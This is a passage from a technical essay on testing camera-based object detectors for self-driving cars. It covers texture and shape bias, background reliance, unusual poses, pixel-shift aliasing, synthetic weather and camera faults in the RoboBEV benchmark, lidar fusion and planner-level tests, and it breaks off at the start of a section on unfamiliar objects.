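A detector can score well by relying on something other than the objects it detects. Training strengthens the network's reliance on any pattern that lowers the error. If nearly every tractor in the training images stands in a field, the network can learn to recognise tractors partly from the field. Test images from the same recordings contain the same pattern, so the score stays high even though the network may miss a tractor on a main road.

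To find out whether a network relies on a property of an image, a tester changes only that property, without changing the correct answer, and measures how far the score falls. Editing can itself damage an image, so the tester also needs a control image that has the same kind of editing but not the change under test. The best-known experiments of this kind used pictures of single objects and networks trained on ImageNet.

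### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%.

The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%, but its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image, then fine-tuning on ordinary ones, brought accuracy to 76.7%. As the backbone of Faster R-CNN, this version reached a mean average precision of 75.1% on Pascal VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs, compared with 70.7% for the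 original network. The version trained only on repainted images scored 70.6%, so a strong preference for shape did not improve detection by itself.

A later paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), disputes the measurement because the texture in the mixed images covered the background as well as the object and included pieces of shape and colour. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have biased them towards shape. A more basic objection is that the test shows which cue the network follows when two conflict, but the network may depend on the other cue in normal images.

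Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time. They cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to break up the overall shape, or used a 6×6 grid to break up local shapes such as a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when local shapes were broken up. They concluded that the network relies mainly on local shape.

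However, the smoothing filter was the weaker of the two changes. By the paper's measures, it left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have done more damage, so the ranking of the two cues is less certain than the paper's title makes it sound.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found another problem with the 2018 images. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The texture preference score doesn't show this because it is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. ResNet-50 scored 0.77 on the 2018 images, where 0.5 means no preference, but 0.49 on clearer images that showed either shape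 or texture.

An engineer can test a driving detector the same way by smoothing labelled camera frames or removing their colour, then comparing recall for each class. Shuffling a whole frame would move the objects, so shuffling has to stay inside each labelled box. The test should use the version of the network that will run in the car, because Kim and colleagues found that storing a ResNet's numbers with fewer bits, a common way to save computation, made it less sensitive to both shape and texture.

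### Background and context

*Noise or Signal* (2020) measures how much a classifier gains from the background. It pastes each object onto a background from another image of the same class, then onto one from a random class. If accuracy is 90% with matching backgrounds and 78% with random ones, the background accounts for 12 percentage points. Both sets contain pasted objects, so any accuracy lost to the pasting itself largely cancels out. The classifiers could also make accurate predictions from backgrounds alone.

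When the background changes, detectors mostly stop reporting objects they had previously found, and this failure matters more to a planner. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) placed objects from COCO photographs on new natural backgrounds and ran five detectors on the results. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false positives fell by 33% to 61%.

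Much of this did not show up in average precision. Faster R-CNN kept 89% of its average precision while its misses more than tripled. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the missed objects. In the least familiar combinations of object and background, the share of objects with any well-placed candidate box fell by 22.5%, but the confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%.

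To check whether pasting caused the whole effect, Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted the objects in unaltered COCO photographs by how strongly each kind of object is associated with the kind of scene it appears in. The detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the fifth with the weakest associations than in the middle fifth. The effect therefore also exists in real photographs, though it is smaller.

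In real photographs, objects in unusual places may be harder to recognise for reasons other than the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) re-examined CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds. Accuracy still differed between the two groups after the background was replaced with grey and the image cropped around the animal, so the background could not explain the whole difference. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) describes a similar control, which places the cut-out object on a background of black, white or random noise.

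*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests computer-generated images of four vehicle types (sedan, minivan, SUV and pickup truck) in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Most standard training methods failed almost completely when the vehicles no longer appeared in their usual settings. Swapping backgrounds during training worked much better. Zlotnikov and colleagues had more modest success with a YOLO detector, a common one-stage design. Adding about 11,000 altered images to its training set, some with new backgrounds and others with moved, resized or rotated objects, reduced misses by 9% to 21%.

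### Familiar poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 3D models of 20 vehicles and 10 other objects found on streets. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier without residual blocks, classified 83% of the images correctly when the objects stood upright at ordinary distances. With random rotations and positions, its accuracy on the median object was only 3.09%. Turning a correctly recognised object by 8 to 10 degrees could change the answer.

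Alcorn and colleagues then took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence and showed them to other networks. ResNet-50 got 99.4% of them wrong. YOLOv3, an object detector, got 75.5% of the poses wrong for the 13 kinds of object it had also learned.

These figures overstate the risk on an ordinary road, since random poses include distant buses hanging upside down. But a lorry on its side after a crash is also in an unusual pose, and the car has to stop for it. Training on more poses did not solve the problem. After Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older classifier, on random poses of their 30 models, its error on those models fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but its error on different models of the same kinds of object was still 89.2%.

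Photographers' habits probably explain part of the problem. *Every9D-22M* (2026), a dataset for estimating orientation, reports that the viewpoints in ImageNet3D cluster sharply around the object's height. Few images show a vehicle from above or below.

Later classifiers improved but did not close the gap. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and networks by having them choose between two names for each rotated object, so guessing would give 50%. People with unlimited viewing time were right 98.9% of the time, and the best network trained only for vision was right 70.1% of the time. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the networks, because about half the rotated images were ones that another network had failed on. On the rest, the best vision network reached 82%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which processes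 both images and text, reached 97.7% on all the rotated images, so learned vision can handle these poses.

The problem persists in recent detectors. When Zlotnikov and colleagues rotated objects within COCO photographs, the five detectors kept 57% of their average precision on those objects, and misses nearly doubled.

A useful test for a driving detector varies one angle at a time and plots recall against it. The tester can then separate everyday poses, such as a car turning across the road, from rare but important ones, such as an overturned van or a fallen cyclist. Distance needs testing together with angle, because Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, found that changing both size and rotation harmed recognition more than changing either alone.

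### Shifts of a few pixels

A convolution with a stride of two gives the same result as computing every output and discarding every second one. Suppose a row of outputs is 0, 8, 0, 8, 0, 8. Keeping the first, third and fifth gives 0, 0, 0. If the image moves by one position, the same step gives 8, 8, 8. This effect is called aliasing, and it is strongest where neighbouring values differ most.

Shifting an image by 32 pixels shifts a ResNet's stride-32 feature map by exactly one cell, apart from effects at the edges, but a 5-pixel shift can change the values in the cells. Alcorn and colleagues found that Inception-v3's classification could change when an object moved only 2 pixels sideways or 4.5 pixels vertically.

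*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) proposes blurring the feature map before the network discards values. If each value in the example becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, every value away from the ends becomes 4, so it no longer matters which ones the network keeps. Blurring can also remove detail the network needs to detect a small, distant pedestrian. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) therefore has the network adjust the blur to the content at each position.

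Neither method removes the problem completely. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) showed that the nonlinear functions between layers also cause aliasing, and redesigned both those functions and the downsampling. An earlier method, in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), guarantees shift invariance only for whole-pixel shifts in which pixels that leave one edge of the image return at the opposite edge. Images from a moving car don't meet these conditions, because new scenery enters at the edge and objects also move by fractions of a pixel.

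The usual measure of sensitivity to small shifts is consistency, the share of images that get the same class before and after a random shift. To test a detector without labels, an engineer can cut 32 crops from one camera frame, each starting one pixel further to the right, then move the resulting boxes back and compare them. If the detector finds an object in some crops but misses it in others, its detection of that object is sensitive to small shifts. Such misses may come and go as the car moves, in which case a tracker can often fill the gaps. If the detector misses the object in every crop, the miss has another cause and is more likely to last for many frames.

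### Whether residual networks are to blame

A ResNet's shortcuts probably don't cause any of these faults. VGG-16 has no shortcuts and classified images by shape even less often than ResNet-50 in the 2018 experiment, at 17.2%. Inception-v3 has none either, and ResNet-50 made nearly all of the same pose errors. Shift sensitivity comes from downsampling, which most convolutional networks use. A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches has a similar weakness, because a 5-pixel shift changes the contents of each patch.

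Training has a large effect even when the network stays the same. Burgert and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s with the same number of parameters, one trained with basic cropping and flipping and the other with a modern recipe. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each network kept, with people for comparison.

| | Overall shape broken up | Local shape broken up | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
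|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT, a vision transformer | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |

Modern training brought ResNet-50 close to ViT in most columns. Part of the gain may come from training on similar damage, since modern recipes often blank out or mix parts of the training images. Newer networks did not always do well. EfficientNet, another convolutional design, kept only 24% of its accuracy when local shapes in the images were broken.

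The table doesn't show whether transformers are better, because the three transformers have more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and were pretrained with different recipes. A fair comparison would train a ResNet and a transformer of similar size on the same images, with the same augmentation and schedule. Burgert and colleagues did not do this, and they leave open how much design and training each contribute.

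Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on rotated objects and found an average accuracy drop of 29.5 percentage points. Convolutional networks and transformers trained on the standard ImageNet set had similarly low accuracy. Networks trained on much larger datasets did better, and the smallest drop, 14.5 points, came from a convolutional network trained with 300 million additional images. The training methods also varied, so dataset size may not explain the whole difference.

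Kim and colleagues controlled for design more tightly by comparing 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. The more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Design still had some effect in a separate comparison, where Swin was more sensitive to shape than a plain vision transformer. Retraining a weak ResNet-50 with a modern recipe is a sensible step before replacing it. Training on driving data may again change what the network relies on, so the tests need repeating afterwards.

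### What has been repeated on driving images

The most direct follow-up work has been on texture. In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze and Grabowsky (2024) trained segmentation networks on versions of street scenes that contained only selected cues, using real images from the Cityscapes dataset and simulated ones from CARLA. Neither shape nor texture clearly dominated, and shape with colour worked surprisingly well without texture. The experiment measured what a network can learn from each cue, and a network trained on complete images might use the cues differently.

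To test the effect of pose, *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) turned cars to different angles in generated street scenes and scored several detectors at each angle. The results also depended on the type of car. When the cars were seen from the front or rear, all but one of the detectors scored higher on SUVs than on any other type.

*Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024) shows real dashcam frames in which four detectors all missed a cyclist and a pedestrian in a distorted posture. These are selected examples, so they show that the failure happens on real roads but not how often.

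A multi-camera detector can also learn to associate certain objects with certain cameras. *AeDet* (2022) tests this on nuScenes by reassigning the six images as if the car had turned 60 degrees clockwise, so that the front image becomes the front-left one. If the detector associates oncoming traffic mainly with the front camera, it may do worse after the change, even though every object looks the same.

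The evidence on backgrounds and small shifts is less direct. ContextShift used general-purpose detectors on everyday photographs, the vehicle test used synthetic images, and the consistency test was designed for classifiers. Engineers cannot apply these percentages to a driving detector, but they can run the same tests on recorded drives and pass the altered detections to the planner to see which failures change the car's path.

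## Testing in bad weather, in darkness and with faulty cameras

Snow, darkness or a failed camera can hide objects that a detector normally recognises easily. Labelled recordings of such conditions are scarce, so most tests simulate them by altering clear images with software. The alterations do not move the objects, so the existing labels remain correct and any fall in the detector's score comes from the alterations.

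### The test procedure

Researchers call such damage a corruption if nobody designed it to deceive the network. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019 to test image classifiers on ImageNet photographs with simulated damage, such as motion blur and compression artefacts. Another 2019 benchmark, subtitled "Autonomous Driving when Winter is Coming", applied the approach to object detection. Recent work such as *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) still cites both.

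Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, extended the method to systems that map the car's surroundings from above. Their benchmark, RoboBEV, covers 33 models, 30 with cameras only and three with cameras and lidar. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the corruptions and their severity. RoboBEV has eight corruptions: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, colour quantisation (which reduces the number of possible colours), camera crash and frame loss. Each has three severities. Darkness, for example, scales the image's brightness by 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3.
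2. Apply every corruption at every severity to the validation images. With six cameras at each of the 6,019 nuScenes validation moments, eight corruptions at three severities produce 866,736 images.
3. Run the detector on these images without retraining it, and calculate its NDS for each corruption and severity.
4. Calculate the corruption error and the resilience rate.
5. Check the results against recordings of real bad weather.

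The corruption error (CE) compares a detector with a baseline detector, for which Xie and colleagues chose DETR3D:

CE = Σ(1 − NDS) / Σ(1 − NDS of the baseline)

The resilience rate (RR) compares the detector with its own score on clean images:

RR = Σ NDS / (3 × clean NDS)

Each sum covers the three severities of one corruption. In snow, BEVFormer-base has an average NDS of 0.186, and the baseline, DETR3D, has 0.191. BEVFormer-base's corruption error is therefore (1 − 0.186) / (1 − 0.191), or 100.7%, slightly worse than the baseline's 100%. Its clean NDS is 0.517, so its resilience rate is 0.186 / 0.517, or 36%.

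Resilience rates should be read alongside clean scores, because a weak detector can keep a large share of a low score. *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023), which describes the benchmark's first version, reports that a small BEVFormer without memory of earlier frames kept 77% of its score, the highest share of any detector, but its NDS under corruption averaged only 0.20. The small version with memory kept 59% and averaged 0.28.

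The 2024 paper lists the average corruption error of BEVerse, a detector with a Swin backbone, as 107.8% in one table and 117.8% in another. The eight individual errors average 107.8%, so the second figure is probably a misprint.

### How much accuracy the detectors keep

All 30 camera-only models did worse on the corrupted images. The table gives the resilience rates for five detectors, with their NDS on clean images in the first row.

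| | DETR3D, ResNet-101 | BEVFormer-base, ResNet-101 | BEVDet, ResNet-50 | BEVDet, ResNet-101 | BEVDet, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean NDS | 0.422 | 0.517 | 0.377 | 0.388 | 0.404 |
| Brightness | 95% | 81% | 68% | 66% | 54% |
| Fog | 93% | 79% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| Colour quantisation | 75% | 68% | 64% | 66% | 56% |
| Camera crash | 68% | 61% | 66% | 68% | 65% |
| Darkness | 66% | 49% | 29% | 29% | 12% |
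| Motion blur | 63% | 52% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Frame loss | 62% | 58% | 51% | 53% | 52% |
| Snow | 45% | 36% | 17% | 21% | 17% |

BEVFormer scores 0.517 on clean images and DETR3D scores 0.422. In snow, BEVFormer keeps 36% of its clean score and DETR3D keeps 45%, so both score about 0.19. In darkness, DETR3D scores higher, at 0.279 against 0.252. BEVFormer keeps a small lead in fog. Across the whole benchmark, detectors that scored higher on clean images usually also scored higher on corrupted ones, but an engineer choosing between two detectors for a snowy region cannot rely on that.

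Snow also greatly reduced scores in other tasks. The overlap score of a network that marks the area covered by vehicles on an overhead map fell from 0.348 to 0.177. For TPVFormer, which predicts which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, the score fell from 0.521 to 0.193.

The size of the visible change in an image is a poor predictor of how much detection worsens. Motion blur hardly alters the distribution of pixel values but cuts BEVFormer's score by about half, while added brightness alters the distribution much more and cuts the score by a fifth. A monitor that checks only the overall brightness of the image could therefore miss a serious fault. Even mild changes in lighting greatly increased the velocity errors, which can mislead the prediction stage even when the detector finds every object.

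### Backbones and depth estimates

BEVDet gives the closest comparison of backbones. In darkness, the versions with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 both keep 29% of their clean NDS, so the extra layers do not help. The Swin-T version has the highest clean NDS of the three but keeps only 12% of it, scoring 0.049 in darkness compared with 0.110 for ResNet-50. Each figure comes from one trained network, but the gap is large, and BEVerse with a Swin-T backbone keeps a similar 13%. Other transformers may behave differently, especially with different pre-training.

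In two detectors that the benchmark tested with both backbones, PolarFormer and SRCN3D, VoVNet did better than ResNet in snow but worse under motion blur. In snow, PolarFormer kept 50% of its performance with ResNet-101 and 54% with VoVNet, while SRCN3D kept 45% and 59%. Under motion blur, PolarFormer kept 70% with ResNet-101 and SRCN3D kept 61%, but both kept only 51% with VoVNet.

Xie and colleagues suggest that a ResNet's layered features and shortcuts make it more sensitive to fine-grained noise such as snowflakes. They found that snow changed the ResNet's features more than VoVNet's, but this does not show why, partly because the VoVNets had received extra pre-training in depth estimation. Testing the explanation would require training networks with and without shortcuts on the same data.

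Explicit depth estimation is a more likely reason for BEVDet's losses in snow and darkness. A wrong depth estimate puts a cyclist's features in the wrong squares of its overhead grid. Xie and colleagues compared the depth maps that BEVDepth, a related detector, produced from clean and corrupted images. Snow and darkness changed the maps most and also caused the largest falls in detection performance.

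DETR3D avoids explicit depth estimates, but it also uses larger images and a backbone pre-trained for 3D detection. PETR, another detector without explicit depth estimates, is a somewhat fairer comparison. With a ResNet-50 that lacked this pre-training, it kept 39% in snow and 43% in darkness, compared with 17% and 29% for BEVDet with the same backbone. PETR's images still had four times as many pixels as BEVDet's, so depth estimation may not account for the whole difference.

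### What the resilience rate leaves out

The camera crash test removes two, four or five of the six cameras, depending on the severity. On average, 61% of the images are missing, but BEVFormer-base keeps 61% of its NDS. Half of NDS comes from the errors of matched boxes, which can stay small even if the detector gets no images of most of the street. Engineers should therefore report mAP, or recall for each camera's field of view, alongside NDS.

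Camera crash and frame loss have similar resilience rates but very different effects on a tracker. In a crash, the same cameras stay off, while in frame loss each camera drops frames at random, with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6. At the mildest setting, the chance that a camera misses six given frames in a row is (1/3)⁶, or about 0.1%, so Apollo's tracker, which deletes a track after six misses, would usually keep the object. After a crash, it would soon delete every object that only the failed cameras could see.

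Scores such as mAP also cover a range of confidence thresholds, while a car usually runs with one. Suppose fog lowers the confidence of a correct box from 0.6 to 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. The planner no longer receives the object, but average precision may barely change if the confidence of other boxes falls too. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore studies separate thresholds for different weather conditions, chosen to keep the expected share of missed objects below a limit, and reports the resulting increase in false positives. A robustness test should at least report recall at the threshold the car will use.

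### Adding lidar

Lidar supplies its own light, so it can make up for much of what cameras lose in the dark. Xie and colleagues corrupted the images given to BEVFusion, a detector that uses both cameras and lidar, and left the lidar data intact. They omitted fog and snow, which would affect both sensors.

| Input to BEVFusion | NDS |
|---|---|
| Lidar only | 0.693 |
| Lidar and clean images | 0.714 |
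| Lidar and images with colour quantisation | 0.704 |
| Lidar and overbright images | 0.702 |
| Lidar and blurred images | 0.698 |
| Lidar and images with cameras missing | 0.696 |
| Lidar and dark images | 0.679 |
| Clean images only | 0.412 |
| Dark images only | 0.108 |

The detector that combined cameras and lidar still scored far above the cameras alone. But with dark images, it scored lower than the lidar-only version, apparently because the network gave the damaged camera features some weight instead of ignoring them. Switching to a lidar-only detector in the dark could avoid this loss, provided the car can detect when its images would make the results worse.

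Losing the lidar reduced BEVFusion's accuracy much more than losing the cameras. When Xie and colleagues set every pixel to zero in a version trained on both sensors, mAP fell from 0.685 to 0.625. When they removed all lidar points, NDS fell to zero. Even when they kept the points in a 90-degree sector ahead of the car, mAP was only 0.079. A version trained on cameras alone reached 0.356, so the images contained useful information, but the combined network had not learned to use it without lidar, which made the cameras a poor backup.

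The loss of lidar points also shows how NDS can understate a failure. With only the forward sector of points left, BEVFusion kept 47% of its NDS but only 12% of its mAP, so an engineer looking at NDS alone might think the detector still half worked.

### Whether synthetic weather predicts real weather

A common way to render fog is the Koschmieder model, which mixes light from the object with light scattered by the fog:

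observed colour = clear colour × t + fog colour × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. When β is 0.03 per metre, t is 0.74 for a pedestrian 10 metres away and 0.17 for one 60 metres away. Most of the colour recorded for the distant pedestrian therefore comes from the fog. The software needs a distance for every pixel, and errors in these distances can make a far object too clear or a near one too faint.

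RoboBEV has settings for the thickness and smoothness of its fog, but not for visibility distance. If the fog hides near and far objects about equally, it may be too easy a test of detecting the distant pedestrians that matter for braking. This could help explain why DETR3D keeps 93% of its score in the fog test.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares performance on synthetic corruptions with performance on ACDC, a dataset of real driving images in adverse conditions. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, although to people the synthetic snow looked different from real snow. It was 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for night. The night correlation was apparently low because the comparison used a general change of brightness, which poorly imitates street lamps, headlights and deep shadow. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic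 fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

The paper concludes that the average over many synthetic corruptions is reliable for comparing models with one another. That supports using a benchmark to choose which detectors to test further, but not using a detector's synthetic fog score to predict how many pedestrians it will miss in real fog.

In one of two checks on their own corruptions, Xie and colleagues found that the pixel distributions of the synthetic images resembled those of real ones. This is weak evidence, because their motion-blur results show that pixel distributions are a poor predictor of a detector's accuracy.

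Their second check used real night and rain recordings from nuScenes. FCOS3D, trained only on daytime images, scored 0.387 by day and 0.085 at night. Adding synthetic corruptions to its training raised the night score to 0.125. Trained only on dry weather, it scored 0.385 in the dry and 0.320 in rain, and adding the corruptions raised the rain score to 0.330. The synthetic images therefore resembled real conditions enough to help, but most of the loss remained, and it was larger at night.

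Real recordings are the better test, but few exist. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that Foggy Driving, a well-known test set, has 101 images. If a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in such a set, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is roughly 82% to 95%, even if every pedestrian counts as an independent case. Small test sets also cannot cover every combination of fog density, lighting and road.

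RoboBEV also lacks several common faults. It brightens images uniformly, which does not reproduce low sun shining into the lens. Tesla crashes have occurred in both glare and fog. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) adds lens stains, bit errors and video compression. *PriorEye* (2026) overlays fingerprints and handprints captured with a real camera, and *FlowAD* (2026) changes the camera's calibration by up to 5% and replaces current images with slightly older ones. An engineer should choose corruptions from the faults that the car's own cameras have had, because an average over eight standard corruptions may not cover them.

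### Training on damaged images

The simplest remedy is to add corrupted images to the training set, a form of data augmentation. Xie and colleagues tried this on five detectors, and the table gives NDS before and after for four of them.

| Detector | Clean | Snow | Darkness | Camera crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 0.517 → 0.517 | 0.186 → 0.381 | 0.252 → 0.364 | 0.315 → 0.327 |
| DETR3D | 0.422 → 0.425 | 0.191 → 0.383 | 0.279 → 0.362 | 0.286 → 0.296 |
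| PETR | 0.455 → 0.426 | 0.263 → 0.385 | 0.231 → 0.371 | 0.292 → 0.281 |
| BEVDet | 0.350 → 0.333 | 0.097 → 0.266 | 0.141 → 0.260 | 0.231 → 0.227 |

BEVFormer and DETR3D doubled their snow scores without losing accuracy on clean images, while PETR and BEVDet lost some. Training with missing cameras hardly helped, since a blank image contains nothing for the network to recognise.

These gains probably overstate the benefit on the road, because the detectors were trained on the same kinds of corruption used in the test. Xie and colleagues advise against using RoboBEV to score detectors trained this way. The gains on real night and rain recordings, 0.039 and 0.010, are better evidence of how much augmentation helps.

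Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, generated fog from estimated distances and found that varied density was more useful than a large number of images. A training set with mixed fog densities worked about as well as a set a third larger with only one density. They recommend training on synthetic fog first and then fine-tuning on real fog. This seems sensible, since the real images can correct some of the simulation's errors.

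### Better starting weights

On RoboBEV, pre-training on a related task gave smaller gains than augmentation, but it did not involve training on the test corruptions. Xie and colleagues initialized BEVDet's ResNet-101 with FCOS3D weights trained for 3D detection. The model's resilience rose from 29% to 37% in darkness, from 58% to 69% under motion blur and from 21% to 25% in snow. It fell from 64% to 55% in fog, and NDS on clean data fell from 0.388 to 0.378.

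They also replaced BEVDet's backbone with one from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the internet. Keeping the CLIP backbone fixed reduced clean NDS from 0.350 to 0.222, so its features needed adapting to the task. Training the detection head first and then the whole network worked better. With augmentation, this version reached an NDS of 0.317 in snow, compared with 0.266 for the ordinary augmented BEVDet. Training the head first helped, probably because an untrained head sends large, unhelpful gradients back into the backbone.

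Of the pre-training methods, M-BEV helped most with missing cameras. It imitates the fault by hiding some of the camera input and having the network reconstruct it. This raised PETR's NDS from 0.235 to 0.276 in a camera crash and from 0.234 to 0.272 under frame loss, larger gains than ordinary augmentation achieved for any detector in the table.

### Using earlier frames

A detector with memory can sometimes use earlier frames to fill a gap in the camera feed. SOLOFusion combines up to 16 frames. Its fullest version kept 71% of its score in a camera crash and 64% when frames were lost, compared with 65% and 56% for a version with a short memory. It did slightly worse than the short-memory version in snow and darkness, which degrade every stored frame in the same way.

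Memory raised BEVFormer-base's average score under corruption from 0.286 to 0.313. Its score on clean images rose even more, so its resilience rate fell from 69% to 60%. Errors in its overhead grid grew over a series of corrupted frames but remained smaller than without memory.

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, use memory to predict what the overhead grid should contain before consulting the damaged images. One network takes the previous grid and the car's own motion and predicts the current grid. A second uses attention to find information in the damaged grid that fits the prediction:

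repaired grid = prediction + α × (information from the damaged grid)

The network learns to set α between 0 and 1, depending on the input. During training, it compares the repaired grid with one built from undamaged images. The method leaves the original backbone unchanged, so engineers can add it to an existing detector such as BEVFormer.

Zhuo and colleagues trained RESBev on fog, brightness, frame loss and two kinds of deliberate manipulation, then tested it on corruptions absent from its training data. With RESBev, BEVFormer-base's NDS rose from 0.302 to 0.509 in snow, from 0.267 to 0.513 in darkness, from 0.298 to 0.512 in a camera crash and from 0.518 to 0.533 on clean data. On a separate task, marking the area covered by vehicles, accuracy fell by no more than about 2% over 50 successive damaged frames. RESBev reduced speed from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second on the test computer and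 increased the number of parameters by 21%.

These scores are not comparable with RoboBEV's, because Zhuo and colleagues chose their own severity levels for the corruptions. Plain BEVFormer scores 0.302 in their simulated snow and 0.186 in RoboBEV's. Their camera crash test removes one, two or four cameras, while RoboBEV's removes two, four or five. All the corruptions were synthetic, and no planner used the results.

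RESBev may also miss objects that appear after a camera fails. A black image contains no information, so anything the method reports in that direction must come from earlier frames or overlapping cameras. It can correctly restore a parked van, but not a child who steps out after the failure. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor cannot anticipate sudden events, which the method must detect from current images. An average score may hardly change if the detector misses every new arrival, because many of the vehicles it covers are parked or moving steadily. A suitable test would measure recall only for objects that first appear after the fault begins.

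Stored maps have a similar limit. Satellite maps can show where a lane goes, but not whether a cyclist is in it. *ReSMap* (2026), which combines satellite maps with memory to detect lanes and other road features, lost 26% of its clean accuracy when all cameras failed. DAMap, which uses lidar, lost 51%. MapTracker, which uses only cameras, lost 46% with just one front camera missing.

### From damaged images to the car's path

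Most recent results for end-to-end planners compare a planned path with a recorded drive. *GraphWorld* (2026) tests planners in simulated snow, rain and fog. SparseDrive, its comparison planner, had average collision rates of 0.30%, 0.31% and 0.36% respectively. GraphWorld's rates were 0.17%, 0.16% and 0.17%, about twice its rate of 0.08% on clean data. GraphWorld and RoboBEV both call their datasets nuScenes-C, but GraphWorld's contains 27 corruptions at five severities, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

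Rates this low are based on very few collisions. Of 6,019 validation moments, 0.08% is about five and 0.17% is about ten. A small drop in performance in fog may also mean that the planner hardly uses its cameras, which can be checked with the blank-image test.

Some planners can adjust themselves as damaged images arrive. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* tested this on six planners at the highest severity of image damage. Snow was the most harmful condition, and adjustment removed 26% of the path error and 20% of the collisions it added. In fog, adjustment removed 58% and 23%, and under changed brightness 25% and 32%. At least two thirds of the added collisions remained in each condition.

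Planners that use language models need similar tests. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) introduces a benchmark that corrupts these planners' camera images, lidar data and written instructions, then scores the planned path. Faulty instructions could change the path even when recognition is perfect, so an engineer has to corrupt each input separately to find the source of an error.

A test based on stopping distance measures danger more directly. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They averaged the confidence of five detectors, two of them with ResNet backbones, and required the average to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign. The first experiment covered 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun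 position and objects blocking the sign.

Fog and low sun impaired detection the most, and the effect grew with distance. Partly hiding the sign delayed detection further. A few drives with a real car showed the same kind of deterioration, but they were too limited to check the simulated figures. The test also does not isolate the effect of a ResNet, because its results are averaged across the five detectors.

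Vassilev and colleagues used the 25.55-metre limit for every weather condition, although it holds only for a dry road. Their formula for stopping distance includes the friction between tyres and road. With a reaction time of one second, a car at 30 mph needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (0.25). A detector that recognises the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain would therefore pass the test, but the car could still slide past the sign. Tests for rain and snow should require detection at a longer distance as well as use damaged images.

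## Testing with unfamiliar objects and places

A detector chooses from a list of classes that its developers fixed before training. If a kangaroo or a loose tyre is in the road, "car", "pedestrian" and "bicycle" are all wrong, and so is "background", because the car must not drive through it. An overturned lorry belongs to a class on the list, but only its roof or underside may be visible from the car, and these look nothing like the lorries in the training images. These are all out-of-distribution objects, meaning objects of a kind absent from the training data or the label list.

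Training can make the problem worse. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that detectors usually learn to treat unlabelled objects as background. If a training image contains an unlabelled tyre, training penalises the detector for reporting it.

### What the logs show

The detector may produce no candidate box near an unfamiliar object, such as a kangaroo. The log then contains nothing at that spot, so an engineer can find the miss only by comparing the log with the video, the lidar points or another detector's output.

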